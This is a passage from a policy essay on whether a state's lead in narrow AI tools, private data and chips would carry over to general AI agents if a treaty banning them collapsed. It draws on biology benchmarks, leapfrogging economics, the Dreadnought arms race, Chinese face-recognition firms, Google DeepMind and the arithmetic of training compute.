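The lagging state would not need to reproduce the leader's medical models, because a general model with the right documents does nearly as well. But it would need the documents. A leader that acquired a general model could give it access to decades of private records the same day, while the defector's model would have only public documents. Stealing the records would only partly solve this, because a leader that suspected spying could plant false ones, and the defector's model might not detect them. When Ha and colleagues reversed the findings in the summaries, every model's score fell to about 1 because none of them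 reliably detected the change.

### The same biological data in two models

The most direct test of what generality adds to private data comes from biology. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a general model with a trillion parameters and extensive added scientific training. The team compared it with a smaller specialised model, Biology-Instruction, on 21 tasks. Most involve predicting a property of a DNA, RNA or protein sequence, such as how brightly a protein will glow. Both models trained on the same biological data, but the team reworded it for Intern-S1-Pro to read more like ordinary text, without changing the biological content.

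Intern-S1-Pro averaged 52.45 and the specialised model 39.24. The biggest difference was on protein fluorescence, where Intern-S1-Pro scored 78.14 and the specialised model 2.57. On predicting what enzymes do, they scored 72.70 and 19.79. The specialised model scored higher on four tasks, including sorting RNA into families, where it scored 63.09 and Intern-S1-Pro 34.50.

Fluorescence and enzyme function together account for nearly half of Intern-S1-Pro's average gain. The median gain across the 21 tasks is about 7 points, which is useful but much smaller than the gap between 2.57 and 78. The rewording might explain part of that gain, so generality could help even less on a typical task.

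The same paper also gives scores for four general models without this special training, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were near the frontier in late 2025. Putting the results side by side separates the value of the data from the value of the larger model:

| Model | Size and general ability | Trained on the biological data | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four general models | High | Apparently not | 6.2 to 12.0 |
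| Biology-Instruction | Low | Yes | 39.2 |
| Intern-S1-Pro | High | Yes | 52.5 |

On these tasks, specialised data mattered more than generality. A small model trained on the data easily beat the best general models without it. Adding the data to a strong general model appears to raise its score by about 40 points, while using the large model instead of the small one with the same data adds 13. Some of the 40 points probably reflect practice with the question format, because the test items resemble the training examples. Newer general models might also do better. But on these tasks, a defector using a model trained only on general text would have fallen far short of the leader's biology tools.

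The fluorescence result points to a further problem for the defector. The specialised model gained almost nothing from the data, and the same information became valuable only in a larger, more general model. If that happens often, a leader's archives contain a good deal that its narrow tools cannot yet extract but general models could. If the treaty collapsed and both states built equally good general models, they would be equal in general agents, but the gap between them in protein engineering could be wider than it was under the treaty.

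A lagging state would also benefit, because it has its own hospitals, laboratories and armed forces, and a general model would get more out of their records than its weak narrow tools did. General models could close much of the gap if the state is behind because its engineers are worse at building tools and its data is about as good as the leader's, but they could widen the gap if it is behind because it lacks the data. A government considering defection would need to know which case it is in, and the answer probably differs from field to field.

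"Specialised" and "general" are also relative terms. Intern-S1-Pro's makers present it as a generalist that beats a specialist, but in SEE it is one of the four science-specialised models that averaged 25.0% and lost to the generalists. These results are compatible because predicting how a protein behaves from its sequence depends on having seen many measured proteins, whereas judging what a blurry gel image does and doesn't prove depends more on careful reading and reasoning. Private data seems to protect a lead much better in the first kind of work than in the second.

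Merging the two kinds of training takes skill, which a state with an excellent archive may still lack. The Shanghai team reports that mixing scientific and ordinary data directly can disrupt a model's reasoning. The team turned database tables into sentences, wrote dozens of differently worded instructions for the same concept, and labelled scientific and general material separately so that the two interfered less with each other.

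The value of specialised data also depends on when it enters training. A model trained on a small specialised dataset only at the end tends to memorise the examples and lose some of its general knowledge. Mixing the same data thinly through pre-training usually works better, because the surrounding text keeps the model from memorising it, and the benefit seems greatest for data that looks least like web pages. This favours a state that has both specialised data and the means to pre-train a general model. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would mostly prevent that combination, so a leader would be adding its data to older models by fine-tuning. After a defection, it could pre-train a new model with the data included from the start. A defector that obtained the same data a year later, with its model already trained, would benefit less from it.

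### Sensors, proteins and the weather

Military sensing is a likely place for a lead in data to survive, because armed forces don't publish their recordings. For the same reason, the evidence has to come from civilian tests. General models are already competitive on pictures. On a benchmark of very large aerial and satellite images, *Intern-S1-Pro*, which had extra scientific training, scored 52.8, while the four general models scored between 46.4 and 51.8. The extra training made little difference, though all five models still got many questions wrong.

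The Shanghai team gave its model, Intern-S1-Pro, a dedicated component for reading raw signals recorded as long series of measurements, such as heart traces and animal calls. The model beat older and mostly smaller general models, which received the signals as text or images, on all nine tasks tested. On one task it scored 88.3 and the best general model 17.9, but on another it led by only 65.6 to 64.1. Radar and sonar also produce such signals. A general model built from public text and photographs would probably help a defector analyse satellite pictures almost immediately, but be of little use with sonar until its developers had added both suitable recordings and a component for reading them.

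Protein structure and weather forecasting are different again, because the best-known specialised systems learned mainly from public data. AlphaFold trained on the Protein Data Bank, an open archive of laboratory-measured structures. GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, learned from a public reconstruction of past weather produced by a European forecasting centre. Their design sets these systems apart. They take in and produce large arrays of numbers, such as the positions of thousands of atoms or the temperature at every point on a grid, and a model that writes text one token at a time is poorly suited to handling such arrays.

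But a general agent doesn't have to imitate them. It can run AlphaFold as a program, just as a biologist does, and then reason about the result. In such fields, a lagging state needs access to the tool. Where developers have published the code and the trained model, as with GraphCast, the state can download them, and its agents can use them as well as the leader's can. Where the leader has kept its best version private, the leader's agents would have better tools. In these fields, the leader's tools would remain useful to its agents after a defection, even if the tools had contributed nothing to building those agents.

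### How public is the data behind agents?

The lagging state's argument depends on general agents, unlike radar tools, being trained on data that anyone can collect. That assumption is broadly true of pre-training, because a defector could use text it had stored before the treaty, and inspectors cannot remove what is already on the web. The assumption is much less true of the material that teaches a model to act, most of which is not on the web.

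Even at the pre-training stage, developers add a lot to the public material. The Shanghai team wanted its model to understand scientific figures, but found that captions in papers rarely describe what a figure shows. It therefore extracted the figures from a huge collection of PDFs, removed duplicates, and had other AI models write detailed descriptions. This produced about 270 billion tokens of training data. Only the team had these descriptions, although many others could obtain the papers. A defector could repeat the work if it had chips and a good model to write the descriptions.

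Three kinds of material matter most for training agents, and different parties would hold them when a treaty began.

**Task environments** are simulated workplaces where a model can practise and a program can score the result. Environments for programming contests cost little because the problems come with tests. For most jobs, somebody has to build the environment, as Moonshot did for K3 and Cursor did for Composer 2. The software to run them is free, but companies have reason to keep the tasks and scoring rules private because those are the valuable part.

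On signing day these environments would belong to the companies that had already built agents, most of them American or Chinese. The Scher draft's research ban would presumably make new environments for broad office work illegal, but a company developing a self-driving car or a robot for one particular job could keep building simulators. A leader whose tools act in the world would therefore legally add practice environments every year, while one whose tools only classify images or read scans would add almost none.

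A defector has some ways round this. It could start from a published dataset, as *OpenThoughts-Agent* did. General models can also help make new environments, and Williams expects roboticists to use Astra for this. A state that kept a strong open model from before the treaty could start generating practice tasks in its first week, though someone would still have to check that the scoring worked. If it had access to a rival's model, it could also train on that model's outputs.

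**Expert-written problems** cover tasks that no program can generate realistically. SEE is a test, not a training set, but it gives an idea of the labour involved. Scientists with or working towards advanced degrees wrote its questions from published papers and their own experiments. At least two experts then checked each question, and the organisers removed or rewrote any that a model could answer without the image. This produced 1,116 questions. Training sets need many more, in law, accounting, engineering and every other field the agent is meant to work in.

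A state can buy most of this specialised data, and no state has a monopoly on experts. A lead in narrow tools would therefore give only a small advantage, mainly in fields where the leader had already paid people to label data. A state with good universities could commission its own training problems, perhaps under the cover of an examination board or a permitted tool project. It would struggle to keep this secret, because hiring thousands of specialists to write and solve problems about office work is hard to hide from a foreign intelligence service, and inspectors would have good reason to look for it.

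**Usage records** are logs of what people ask AI systems to do, where the systems fail and how users correct them. They belong to whoever runs a popular product, and they are the hardest of the three to buy or imitate. They would keep growing under the Scher draft, which could let existing chatbots stay in service. Aguirre's caps allow newer and larger passive models, which would presumably attract more use and produce richer logs.

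How much these logs would help depends on the product. A face-recognition company would collect more images of faces, which would help little in training an agent. A chatbot's records show which questions people ask and which answers satisfy them, but include few of the long sequences of actions that an agent has to learn. A coding agent's records include many such sequences, with the commands it ran, the errors that came back and the point at which a person took over. If the agreement permitted coding agents, their makers would collect almost ideal training data for a general agent during the treaty, at least in one field.

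So the leader's specialised data overlaps with the data used to train agents only where its tools already behave somewhat like agents. Treaty drafters could influence this directly by requiring companies to delete detailed records of agents at work, or by forbidding their use for training. Either rule would narrow the data gap between the two states if one of them defected, but it would also give a lagging state one less reason to stay in the agreement.

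## What happened to earlier leaders when the technology changed?

Many leaders have had a new technology replace the one they were best at. Britain had the world's largest battle fleet in 1906, when a new kind of battleship made older ones obsolete. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, China had some of the best face-recognition companies, and Google DeepMind had the best programs for playing Go and predicting protein shapes.

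Three cases can't establish a rule, and much of the evidence in the two AI cases concerns companies, not states. All these leaders were also free to start on the new technology at any time, while a leader bound by a treaty would not be. But we can still use the cases to compare the advantages that lost their value with those that kept it.

### Why experience can hold a leader back

*Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) offers an economic explanation for why leading nations fall behind. One of its examples is the Netherlands, where income per head in 1700 was about 50% higher than in Britain. The Dutch were doing well out of shipping, banking and trade, so they had little reason to take up cotton spinning. The poorer English took it up, and by 1820 Britain was richer.

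The model has two countries with equal workforces, called Britain and America. Both can grow food equally well, but in manufacturing, output per worker depends on experience. A₁(K) is output per worker with the first technology in a country that has already made K goods with it. Output rises with K, but by less and less. Experience stays in the country that gained it, because people pass most of it on in person and find it hard to write down.

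Britain starts far ahead, so it makes all the manufactured goods and keeps getting better at making them, while America grows food and learns nothing about manufacturing. If people spend a share μ of their income on manufactured goods, British wages settle at μ/(1−μ) times American wages.

Then a second technology arrives. It is better than the first for a country with equal experience of both, but Britain has no experience with it and a great deal with the old one. At first, therefore, a British worker would produce less with it:

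A₂(0) < A₁(K)

No British firm switches. American firms pay lower wages, so for them the new technology is profitable as soon as

A₂(0) / A₁(K) > (1−μ)/μ

Suppose people spend 60% of their income on manufactured goods, which makes British wages 1.5 times American ones. A British worker makes 100 units a year with the old technology and would at first make only 80 with the new one, so British firms keep the old one. An American firm can match the British price if each worker makes 67 units, so it makes a profit at 80. American firms start producing with the new technology, gain experience quickly and eventually overtake British firms, whose old technology has little room left for improvement.

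Brezis and colleagues list four conditions for this to happen. They fit a broken treaty rather badly:

| Condition in the model | After a defection |
|---|---|
| Wages are much higher in the leading country | Matters little, since governments would decide whether to build agents |
| The new technology looks unproductive to experienced producers | Unlikely, since general agents already did useful work in 2026 |
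| Experience with the old technology is not very useful in the new one | Uncertain, because this is the same as low conversion |
| The new technology can eventually become much more productive | The lagging state is counting on it |

The model assumes the third condition, so a government can't use the model as evidence for it.

The second condition matters just as much, because the leader in the model loses its lead by not wanting the new technology. Even a British firm that foresaw everything would wait, since it gains experience only if the whole country switches. Brezis and colleagues note that a well-informed government could fix this by paying firms to switch early. After a defection, the decision would be made by a government that knew what agents were worth. It would be late only because it had kept its promise, which it could abandon as soon as it discovered the breach.

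The model is also little help in predicting when a follower will overtake a leader. The English took up to a century to overtake the Dutch. Brezis and colleagues wondered in 1993 whether Japan was about to overtake the United States, but it never did in terms of what incomes can buy.

### Why complex weapons are hard to copy

Leapfrogging also requires the lagging country to master the new technology. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that this has become much harder for advanced weapons. In their account, an imitator has an advantage only if it can easily build the industry it needs and the leader's know-how spreads easily. Both were roughly true around 1900. Japan's navy consisted mostly of British-built warships in 1905, and by 1913 it had commissioned two warships that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts.

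Weapons have since become far more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 used 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 of 2015 used 5.6 million. Every added part can interfere with others. Thousands of engineers know how to prevent this, but they hold that knowledge in their heads, so stolen blueprints leave out much of what a copier needs.

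Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts at imitation. Germany quickly matched the design of the British *Dreadnought* despite several obstacles. China struggled to match the American F-22 fighter despite help from foreign investment, trade and large-scale cyber espionage. In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019), Mauro Gilli said that China had worked on the relevant type of engine since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in ten years. Its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests. China has since fitted its own engines to its J-20 stealth fighter, so the technology's complexity delayed it by decades but did not stop it.

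Two cases a century apart differ in many ways besides complexity, and other scholars dispute the conclusion. Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) debated it in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal as the article. Michael Horowitz had earlier written that specific technologies are not difficult to copy.

Both theories assume that experience doesn't transfer easily between countries, but they differ on whether it transfers between technologies. In the leapfrogging model, experience with the old technology is no help with the new one. In Gilli and Gilli's account, skill in designing and integrating weapons builds up over decades, and presumably much of it carries over from one aircraft to the next. The lagging state would therefore benefit if general agents differ from narrow tools as much as cotton spinning differed from Dutch shipping, while the leader would benefit if the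 change is more like moving from one fighter to the next.

Neither account fully fits AI. A copied model works exactly as well as the original, which isn't true of a jet engine built from stolen drawings. Gilli and Gilli's argument therefore applies much better to training a new model than to running a stolen or downloaded one.

Andrea Gilli added in the same interview that experience of this kind is lost quickly when nobody uses it. A treaty that stopped all large general training would weaken those skills in both states. The leader would lose less if building its permitted tools used some of the same skills. Engineers would stay in practice at running big jobs if they trained a large weather or protein model on thousands of chips, but not if they only tuned a small face recogniser.

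### HMS Dreadnought

Earlier battleships mixed a few heavy guns with many lighter ones. HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain commissioned in December 1906, carried ten heavy guns of the same size, and steam turbines made it faster than any battleship afloat. According to Centro Naval, an Argentine naval institution, British critics objected that the ship would make the rest of their own fleet obsolete, and that Germany could compete on equal terms if it began building such ships. Britain's position resembled that of a leader in narrow tools whose rival starts building general agents.

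The critics were right about the old ships. As Sandhaus, in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*, puts it, the new design "eliminated the existing British advantage" and gave Germany an opportunity. Supporters of the ship replied that Britain was still the world's largest shipbuilder. Ross (2004), in *Dreadnought*, lists the new battleships and battlecruisers (faster, more lightly armoured ships with similar guns) in each year's building programme:

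| Programme | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1905 | 4 | 0 |
| 1906 | 3 | 2 |
| 1907 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 5 |

In 1909 Britain ordered eight more dreadnoughts, while Germany was ordering four a year. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the British fleet had 37 of these ships and the German fleet had 21. Gilli and Gilli treat Germany as a successful imitator because it had caught up in design, though it never matched Britain in numbers.

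Britain carried over much more than its shipyards when it built HMS *Dreadnought*. According to 1914-1918-online's *Dreadnought, HMS*, the builders used guns and turrets already finished for other ships. That helped them get from laying the keel to the first sea trial in 366 days, a record for the type. Britain's next few battleships took about two years each, roughly as long as the *Nassau*, Germany's first dreadnought. British yards were therefore about as fast as German ones, but Britain had more of them.

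Britain was the first to adopt the new battleship design, whereas the leapfrogging model predicts that it would have kept to the old one. The model's second and third conditions did not hold. The Admiralty, which decided for the whole navy, could see that the new ship was better from the day it sailed, and experience with the old ships was very useful in building the new ones.

A treaty would have changed the early numbers, so this example is less reassuring for a leader in tools than it looks. After three programmes Britain led by five ships, four of them ordered in 1905, when Germany ordered none. Over the next two years Britain ordered six and Germany five, so Britain owed most of its early lead to moving first. If both countries had promised not to build such ships and Germany had broken the promise, only Germany would have been building them in those first months. Britain could still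 have outbuilt Germany later, as the 1909 order suggests, but for a year or two it might have had fewer modern battleships.

The race also distracted Germany from other weapons. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Lessons from the Anglo-German Arms Race for the United States Navy* points out that Germany concentrated on battleships and neglected submarines, which turned out to matter more. Similarly, a state that is behind in tools might do better to develop a different kind of tool that the leader's capacity does less to counter than to start a contest in which that capacity gives the leader an advantage.

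### Police video and face recognition

The same shipyards built both old and new warships. Language models and face-recognition systems less obviously have much in common, and China offers the best test of whether they share anything useful. Chinese police buy a lot of face-recognition software, and the companies that supply it get access to surveillance video that nobody else has.

In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman measured whether this data helps companies build other products. They identified 7,837 Chinese face-recognition firms and matched them to government contracts from 2013 to 2019. One contract, with a police department in Heilongjiang province, was for a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

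Firms that win police contracts differ from firms that don't, so Beraja and colleagues compared only firms that had won them but probably received different amounts of data. They called a contract data-rich if the local authorities had bought an above-median number of high-resolution cameras per person before it, and data-scarce otherwise. The first police contract was data-rich for 387 firms and data-scarce for 532. They used official software registrations to count each firm's products before and after that contract. A neural network sorted the products into commercial software, such as systems for shops, and software for government.

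Three years after the contract, the firms with data-rich contracts had released about 1.9 more commercial products than the other firms, an increase of 20.2% over the pre-contract level. They had also released 2.9 more government products. The two groups had followed similar trends before the contracts.

Contracts in areas with many cameras might have brought other benefits, so Beraja and colleagues also checked for those. The effect held when they controlled for the contract's value, the area's wealth and the tasks required. It also held when they left out Beijing and Shanghai, where political connections matter most, and when they left out firms working in their home province. The effect also appeared among subsidiaries that had less reputation to gain because their parent company had already won a government contract.

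One reason for caution is that Beraja and colleagues counted cameras near the police department rather than measuring the video that firms used. Another is that the neural network identified a product's intended customer correctly only 72% of the time, though stricter sorting left the result unchanged. The effect is also modest. Commercial output rose by about 5.8 products after a data-scarce contract and 7.7 after a data-rich one, so the richer data accounted for about a quarter of the larger rise.

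The study is good evidence that private data carries over from one face-recognition product to another, but it does not cover language models. Its most relevant finding is that firms with data-rich contracts also produced more software for storing, transmitting and managing data. Some of that skill would presumably help anyone who trains a large model. But when Beraja and colleagues controlled for how much such software a firm had already produced, their estimate for commercial products barely changed. The firms seem to have gained mainly from the video itself and the algorithms trained on it, which are the parts least likely to help with a general agent.

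### China after ChatGPT

In 2018 the investor Kai-Fu Lee argued in *AI Superpowers* that China's abundance of data would soon matter more than America's lead in research. Roach objects in *Stephen Roach thinks China is poorly positioned to capitalise on recent advances* that Lee left out the rise of large language models. Che writes in *OpenAI's ChatGPT took the AI world by storm a year ago* that China competed well with the United States through the 2010s and led in some areas, such as face recognition. A year after ChatGPT appeared, China had more than 100 language models, but American companies still led the field. Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT appeared to surprise Chinese technology companies, even though they had invested heavily in AI for a decade.

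China was already building general models. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) examines 26 large Chinese models released between 2020 and 2022 and judges the best of them "not far behind" Western ones. Huawei and its partners released PanGu-α, with 207 billion parameters, within a year of OpenAI announcing GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

Those parameter counts were misleading. Huawei's team stopped training PanGu-α after 40 billion tokens, so the model used only about a fifth as much computing as GPT-3. Alibaba planned to train its PLUG model for 120 days but stopped after 35. WuDao 2.0, from a state-backed institute in Beijing, was a collection of separate models, although observers abroad had believed it was one enormous model that could do everything from writing to protein folding. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an Asterisk interview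 from about that time, the interviewee calls overestimating China's AI a consistent misconception.

The lag was partly due to chips. Only three of the 26 project teams said they had trained their models without chips from Nvidia, an American company, and US export controls were starting to limit the supply. Text was probably another cause. Most of the models learned mainly from Chinese-language sources, and in *China's ChatGPT Fever*, Zhang (2023) translated commentary in which Chinese writers asked whether the country's data was actually a weakness. Even with more surveillance video than any other country, China could easily have been short of good web pages. OpenAI also had years of practice in using human feedback to turn a language model into a useful assistant, and engineers learn little about that from classifying faces.

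According to MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble*, heavy state requirements also made Chinese developers start late, and the public got the first eight approved models only in August 2023. That part of the delay was unrelated to whether a lead in narrow tools converts into a lead in general agents. A government willing to break a treaty to get general agents would presumably waive its own rules.

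### What happened to the vision companies

If a lead in face recognition converted well, China's vision companies should have been among the first to catch up. Four of them, SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and CloudWalk, were famous enough to be called the "Four Dragons" of AI vision. None of them appears among the developers of Ding and Xiao's 26 models. That list was not meant to cover every model, but it includes the most significant ones.

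SenseTime, the largest of the four, changed course most completely. In 2021 nearly half of its revenue came from "smart city" systems that analysed camera footage for security, traffic and city management. Du and Yu report in *Why China's Four Dragons of AI Vision in Vertical Fields Have Fallen* that this business had almost disappeared by the end of 2024. The company reorganised around generative AI and planned to split off its work on cars, household robots, medicine and retail. A person familiar with its investments told Du and Yu that its managers had reacted too slowly.

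SenseTime's reorganisation suggests what it thought it could reuse. The new core business included foundation models, applications and a large computing facility that the company had opened before ChatGPT appeared. The facility's chips could train a language model, but the street cameras that had supplied the company's best data had no obvious role.

The other three did less with general models. According to an AI-generated digest that accompanies Du and Yu's article on Caixin's website, Megvii concentrated on warehouse robots and cars, and Yitu adapted its existing vision systems. CloudWalk released a large model in 2023 but stayed mainly in security and gained little from the model. According to the digest, executives also left the vision companies to work on generative AI elsewhere. Where that happened, their expertise helped China but not the companies that had developed it.

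SenseTime's decline is an imperfect test of whether a lead in narrow AI carries over to general agents, because the change in technology wasn't the company's only problem. Caixin's *China's Facial Recognition Giant Changes Focus as the AI Race Speeds Up* (2025) attributes much of its trouble to the pandemic and China's economic slowdown. The United States also put SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu on a trade blacklist in 2019. A healthier company might have responded to the new technology earlier, and a government could have given it money and chips.

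Vision companies were serious competitors for a while. KrASIA's *China's Surge in AI Sees Large Language Models Take Center Stage* lists them among the three main groups of Chinese large-model developers, along with internet platforms and new start-ups. But the companies that came closest to the American frontier were from the other two groups. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, as near the frontier. UnHerd (2026) relays a report that a Zhipu model could rival leading American systems at cybersecurity tasks, though Chinese models were still weaker in autonomous operation. Moonshot built Kimi K3, and developers in several countries built on Alibaba's Qwen models.

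Most of these companies had relevant experience before ChatGPT. Alibaba worked on several of the models in Ding and Xiao's sample. Zhipu helped build GLM-130B, an open language model released in August 2022. Moonshot was new, but its founder, Yang Zhilin, had co-founded Recurrent AI, one of Huawei's partners on PanGu-α. They caught up by building on earlier work with general models rather than on China's lead in face recognition. But China's best models still trail American ones by several months or more, according to congressional testimony by Chan.

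DeepSeek is the exception, and it supports the leader's case. It grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used machine learning to trade shares and had bought thousands of Nvidia chips to do it. A program that predicts share prices is a very narrow tool with no obvious use in a language model. But High-Flyer's chips, money and engineers transferred very well to building language models. A government that assessed its rival only by its finished tools would have missed these resources.

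### Google DeepMind

DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, had the strongest record in narrow AI of any laboratory. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaFold won a protein structure prediction contest by a wide margin in 2020. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, managers at Google reportedly declared a "code red". The company rushed out its own chatbot, Bard, in early 2023. That April it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and in December it released the first Gemini models. By 2025 Gemini was competing for first place, and in 2026 Gemini 4 Argon had the top score on the *Science Edge Evaluation* by Han and colleagues.

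Google was already more than a maker of narrow tools when it lost ground to a newcomer and then recovered in two or three years. Its researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, in 2017. DeepMind itself had built a language model, Chinchilla, earlier in 2022. As Ding and Xiao note, Chinchilla ended the race for ever larger models by showing that more training data could matter as much as size. Google also had its own AI chips and an enormous collection of text. In the treaty's terms, it was a leader that already had passive general models.

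Google's slowness may therefore have had little to do with ability. It had built chatbots but had not released them to the public, and it earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results, which a good chatbot might have made less valuable. Economists call this the replacement effect, in which an established monopolist has less reason to innovate because it still profits from the old technology. Brezis and colleagues discuss it as an alternative to their own explanation. A state could have the same problem if its defence companies earned their money from narrow tools, but an open breach of the treaty would probably overcome it quickly.

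In June 2023 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told *Wired* that Gemini would combine some of the strengths of narrow systems like AlphaGo with the language abilities of large models. AlphaGo had learned by reinforcement learning and planned by searching through possible moves, and both methods looked useful for a model that had to solve problems in many steps. Nobody outside the company had seen Gemini at that point, so his statement is better evidence of the company's intentions than of what worked.

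Google DeepMind's results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, are a rough check on whether a lead in narrow tools carries over to general ones. In 2024 the company entered two specialised systems. One, AlphaProof, adapted the method behind AlphaGo's successor to search for formal proofs. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal, but people first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took days. A year later a version of Gemini read the problems in ordinary English, worked within the contest's time limit and scored 35, enough for gold. The company said it had trained this version with new reinforcement learning techniques that used data on theorem proving and multi-step problem solving.

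The general model overtook the specialised systems within a year, as o3 overtook o1-ioi in programming. But the methods and data that Google DeepMind developed for those systems seem to have helped the general model overtake them. Such a link is much harder to find for AlphaFold, beyond the experience of running an ambitious scientific project.

OpenAI also reused a game-playing method in a more general system, very profitably. In 2017 its researchers published PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, which they used to train programs that beat professional players at the video game Dota 2. They later used PPO to train language models on human feedback, the technique that made ChatGPT pleasant to use. But because OpenAI had published PPO, any competitor could use it too. Reusing a method this way helps the leader only if it keeps the method secret or has people who are unusually good at applying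 it.

### When the leader has to wait

Google released Gemini thirteen months after ChatGPT, and China took about twenty-six months to produce R1. Both had worked on general models before ChatGPT and were free to do so. A leader that a treaty had kept out of the field for ten years could take longer to respond, though whoever broke the treaty would be just as out of practice.

The three cases also differ in what a treaty would have let the leader keep. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a leader like Britain would keep its main asset, because the closest equivalent of its shipyards is chips, which the draft lets states keep. A leader like Google would keep its chips and its old language models, but its researchers would get out of practice at training large new ones. The Chinese vision companies' assets were mainly their tools and their video. The draft would let a state keep improving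 such tools and collecting such video indefinitely, although these assets helped least in building a general model.

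## How far does a lead in compute carry over?

High-Flyer could train language models on chips it had bought for trading shares because both jobs are mostly the same arithmetic. A neural network stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers, and training or running it means multiplying such tables together an enormous number of times. This is true of protein models, face recognisers and general agents. A state with data centres full of chips for its narrow tools can therefore switch most of those chips to general models by loading different software.

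Companies already reassign chips in this way. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* adds that the top labs probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. After a defection, the leader's government would have to outbid or overrule the current customers, but it wouldn't have to build anything first.

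It also matters little whether the owner bought the chips to train models or to run them. IFP, an American think tank, compared Nvidia's Blackwell chips with the older H200. For running finished models, the two were about equal on many jobs, though Blackwell was up to five times better on the jobs that suited it best. In training, Blackwell was 1.5 times better, so a developer using H200s could build an equally capable training cluster for about 50% more money.

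### Chips that are hard to convert

The processor inside a smart camera or a car usually has room for one small network, and new software can't make a large general model fit. Some data-centre chips can run finished models but are poor at training them. A state whose tools work mostly inside cameras and drones could own millions of processors but have very few worth converting to work on general agents.

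Weak networking is a separate problem because it leaves chips idle. In a large training run, each chip processes its own share of the data, and then all the chips exchange corrections before the next step. If the calculation takes ten seconds and the exchange takes another ten, the chips sit idle half the time. Large clusters keep the exchange short with expensive cables and switches. A thousand small clusters in hospitals and police stations, joined by ordinary internet lines, could spend most of their time waiting.

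Scattered chips are still good for small experiments and for running copies of a finished agent, since separate copies don't need to exchange data at every step. A leader whose chips are scattered would be slow to train an agent but well equipped to use one.

Chinese policy already reflects these differences between chips. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* cites reports that officials told Chinese labs to run their models on Chinese chips, while considering Nvidia's H200 for advanced research. Blablová and Rahman acknowledge in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Chinese hardware is catching up in computing power and data transfer, but Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia. Outsiders can't always tell which chips a lab used. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) cites reports that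 DeepSeek trained its V4 model on Huawei's chips, while Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published the same month, cites reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips.

### One training run, three sizes of cluster

On paper an H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, but in a large training run it manages perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful ones. Suppose that training a general agent takes 10²⁶ FLOP. The work needed, in chip-days, is

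10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million

Dividing by the number of chips gives the length of the run. The table also shows a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, and it assumes that larger clusters lose nothing to networking.

| H100-class chips | Run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Run of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 21 hours | 29 days |
| 600,000 | 3.5 hours | 5 days |

The smallest and largest clusters match real batches of chips. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that several large Chinese internet companies had each recently obtained roughly 10,000 H200s, which do arithmetic about as fast as H100s. Another 600,000 or so were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval to import them. Connecting that many chips for a single run would be very hard, so five days is optimistic.

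The run itself is affordable for any large state. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) puts the cost of 10²³ FLOP at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. A run a thousand times larger should cost hundreds of millions, if costs rise in proportion. Owning the cluster costs much more. At $30,000 a chip, 100,000 chips cost $3 billion, excluding the building and electricity.

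These costs could rise a lot. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the hardware cost of the leading machines had doubled every year, while the compute used in the largest training runs had grown by a factor of four to five each year. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projects that, if such trends continue, one frontier model will need millions of chips by 2030. A lagging state with 100,000 chips is a serious competitor if general agents take 10²⁶ FLOP to train, but not if they take 10²⁸.

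### Training, experiments and copies

In the example, a leader with 100,000 chips finishes 260 days before a defector with 10,000. But a very large stock of chips helps least in the final training run, once the other side has enough for a run of its own. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. China has about a tenth of that, or 1.7 million, which is seventeen times the larger cluster in the example. Those chips have many owners and vary in quality, but a determined government could probably assemble 100,000 good ones. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that even American companies spent only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models.

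Experiments use much of the remaining compute. Before the final training run, developers try different mixtures of data, network designs and reinforcement learning settings, mostly on smaller models. A state with ten times the chips can try ten ideas at once instead of one after another. This advantage could matter more after a treaty than it does now, because neither side would have an up-to-date training method and both would have to find out which of their old methods still worked on new hardware.

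Running more experiments doesn't speed up research in proportion, because many depend on the results of earlier ones. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) guesses that a leading American lab with about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart would do research about 1.9 times as fast, if their models were equally good. That is close to the square root of 3.5. If research speed also grew with the square root of compute for a whole country, nine times the compute would make research about three times as fast.

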